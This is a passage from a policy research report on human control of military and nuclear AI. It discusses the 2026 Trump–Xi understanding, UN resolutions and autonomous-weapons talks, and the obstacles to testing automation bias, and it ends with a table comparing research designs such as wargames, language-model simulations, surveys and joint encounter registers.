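On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi also reached an understanding about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. These promises differ, since a single interception at sea is a military decision but hardly a major operation. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. China's foreign ministry called for AI to stay under human control but did not mention specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz.

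The Czech article also raises the question of whether approving an entire operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm every strike. Researchers could test that difference in a wargame by randomly assigning teams to one rule or the other. The understanding gives them no information about what either military does now. It also would not reduce automation bias, because a human is still involved in the decision when a commander accepts a machine's bad advice.

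Older statements differ in the same way. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. That promise might apply to a decision aid, and it is wider than the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Su and colleagues find that states have yet to define which actions must remain under human oversight. Researchers can use the different wordings as experimental conditions, but not as evidence of how any state's system works.

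In late 2025, the United Nations General Assembly voted on a resolution about the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. More than 100 states voted for it, while the United States and Russia voted against. Votes and the explanations governments give for them are public, so researchers can compare national positions over time. But a state can oppose a particular text without supporting automated launch, and such a resolution can't require any state to release its records.

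The UN discusses autonomous weapons separately. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports wide support for action there, but a conference in November 2026 agreed only to hold more talks on possible rules within two years. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed regulation, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). The states also failed to review how they were carrying out the existing convention. Such a review might have given researchers national accounts to compare.

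Russia joined China and the United States that month in promising a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals. The dialogue would be an obvious place to ask for the Soviet files on RYAN, though nothing suggests that anyone will.

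### Reasons to refuse a test

Officials may refuse a test because they fear the result. If it showed that staff raise needless nuclear alerts on the software's advice, officials would have to explain why they bought it. In the US, Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information to prevent embarrassment, but allows them to classify weaknesses in defence systems. A finding that officers accept false warnings would be embarrassing and would also reveal a weakness, so if an official withheld it, outsiders could not tell whether the motive was to protect the country or a career.

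The security objection is often sound. In the collision game, the militants would benefit from knowing which kinds of false data people believe. Researchers can publish how often staff accepted the false message without publishing the message itself. They can also agree to delay publication for a fixed period. Specialists who find flaws in commercial software often give the maker 90 days to fix them before publishing, though a military would need longer.

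Allies could also pool their results. If three ministries each tested 24 cells and published only the combined counts, nobody outside could tell whose staff had performed worst. But pooling would hide differences between the countries, so it would be better for testing a claim about people in general than one about a particular command system.

The governments most confident in their software may be the most likely to agree to a test, which would make the published results too reassuring. Researchers should therefore report how many ministries they asked and how many refused. They can tell hesitant ministries that a test would let them learn about their own staff before any rival did. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price."

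### What each design needs

Some designs have an easy version and a hard one. Anyone can compile a register from public reports, but the table lists the harder, joint version. The survey row covers publics and legislators in Britain, France and Germany. Surveying serving officers would require a willing government, and surveying officials in China or Russia would require a rival's cooperation. Entries marked with an asterisk are judgements, as is the sorting into groups.

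| Design | Access needed | Who can refuse | Likely time, and cost where published | What can be published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Possible now** | | | | |
| Wargames with human players | players, but no officials | ethics board, players | one to two years* | everything except players' names |
| Language-model simulations | the models | companies that control access* | weeks to months* | prompts, settings and all results |
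| Surveys in other countries | survey panels, legislators | ethics boards, legislators | about a year* | everything except individual identities |
| Archival study of US warning systems | released files, then new requests | agencies that hold the files | one to two years for released files*; more than ten for some requests | all findings and a list of refusals |
| **One willing government** | | | | |
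| Tests inside exercises | serving officers, an exercise network | ministry, commanders, review boards, each officer | two to three years* | public protocol and agreed counts, but not the annex* |
| **Rival states must cooperate** | | | | |
| Joint register of encounters | both sides' logs | either government, at any time | five years or more*; $100,000 for CNAS's study of a related agreement | yearly totals, perhaps after a delay* |
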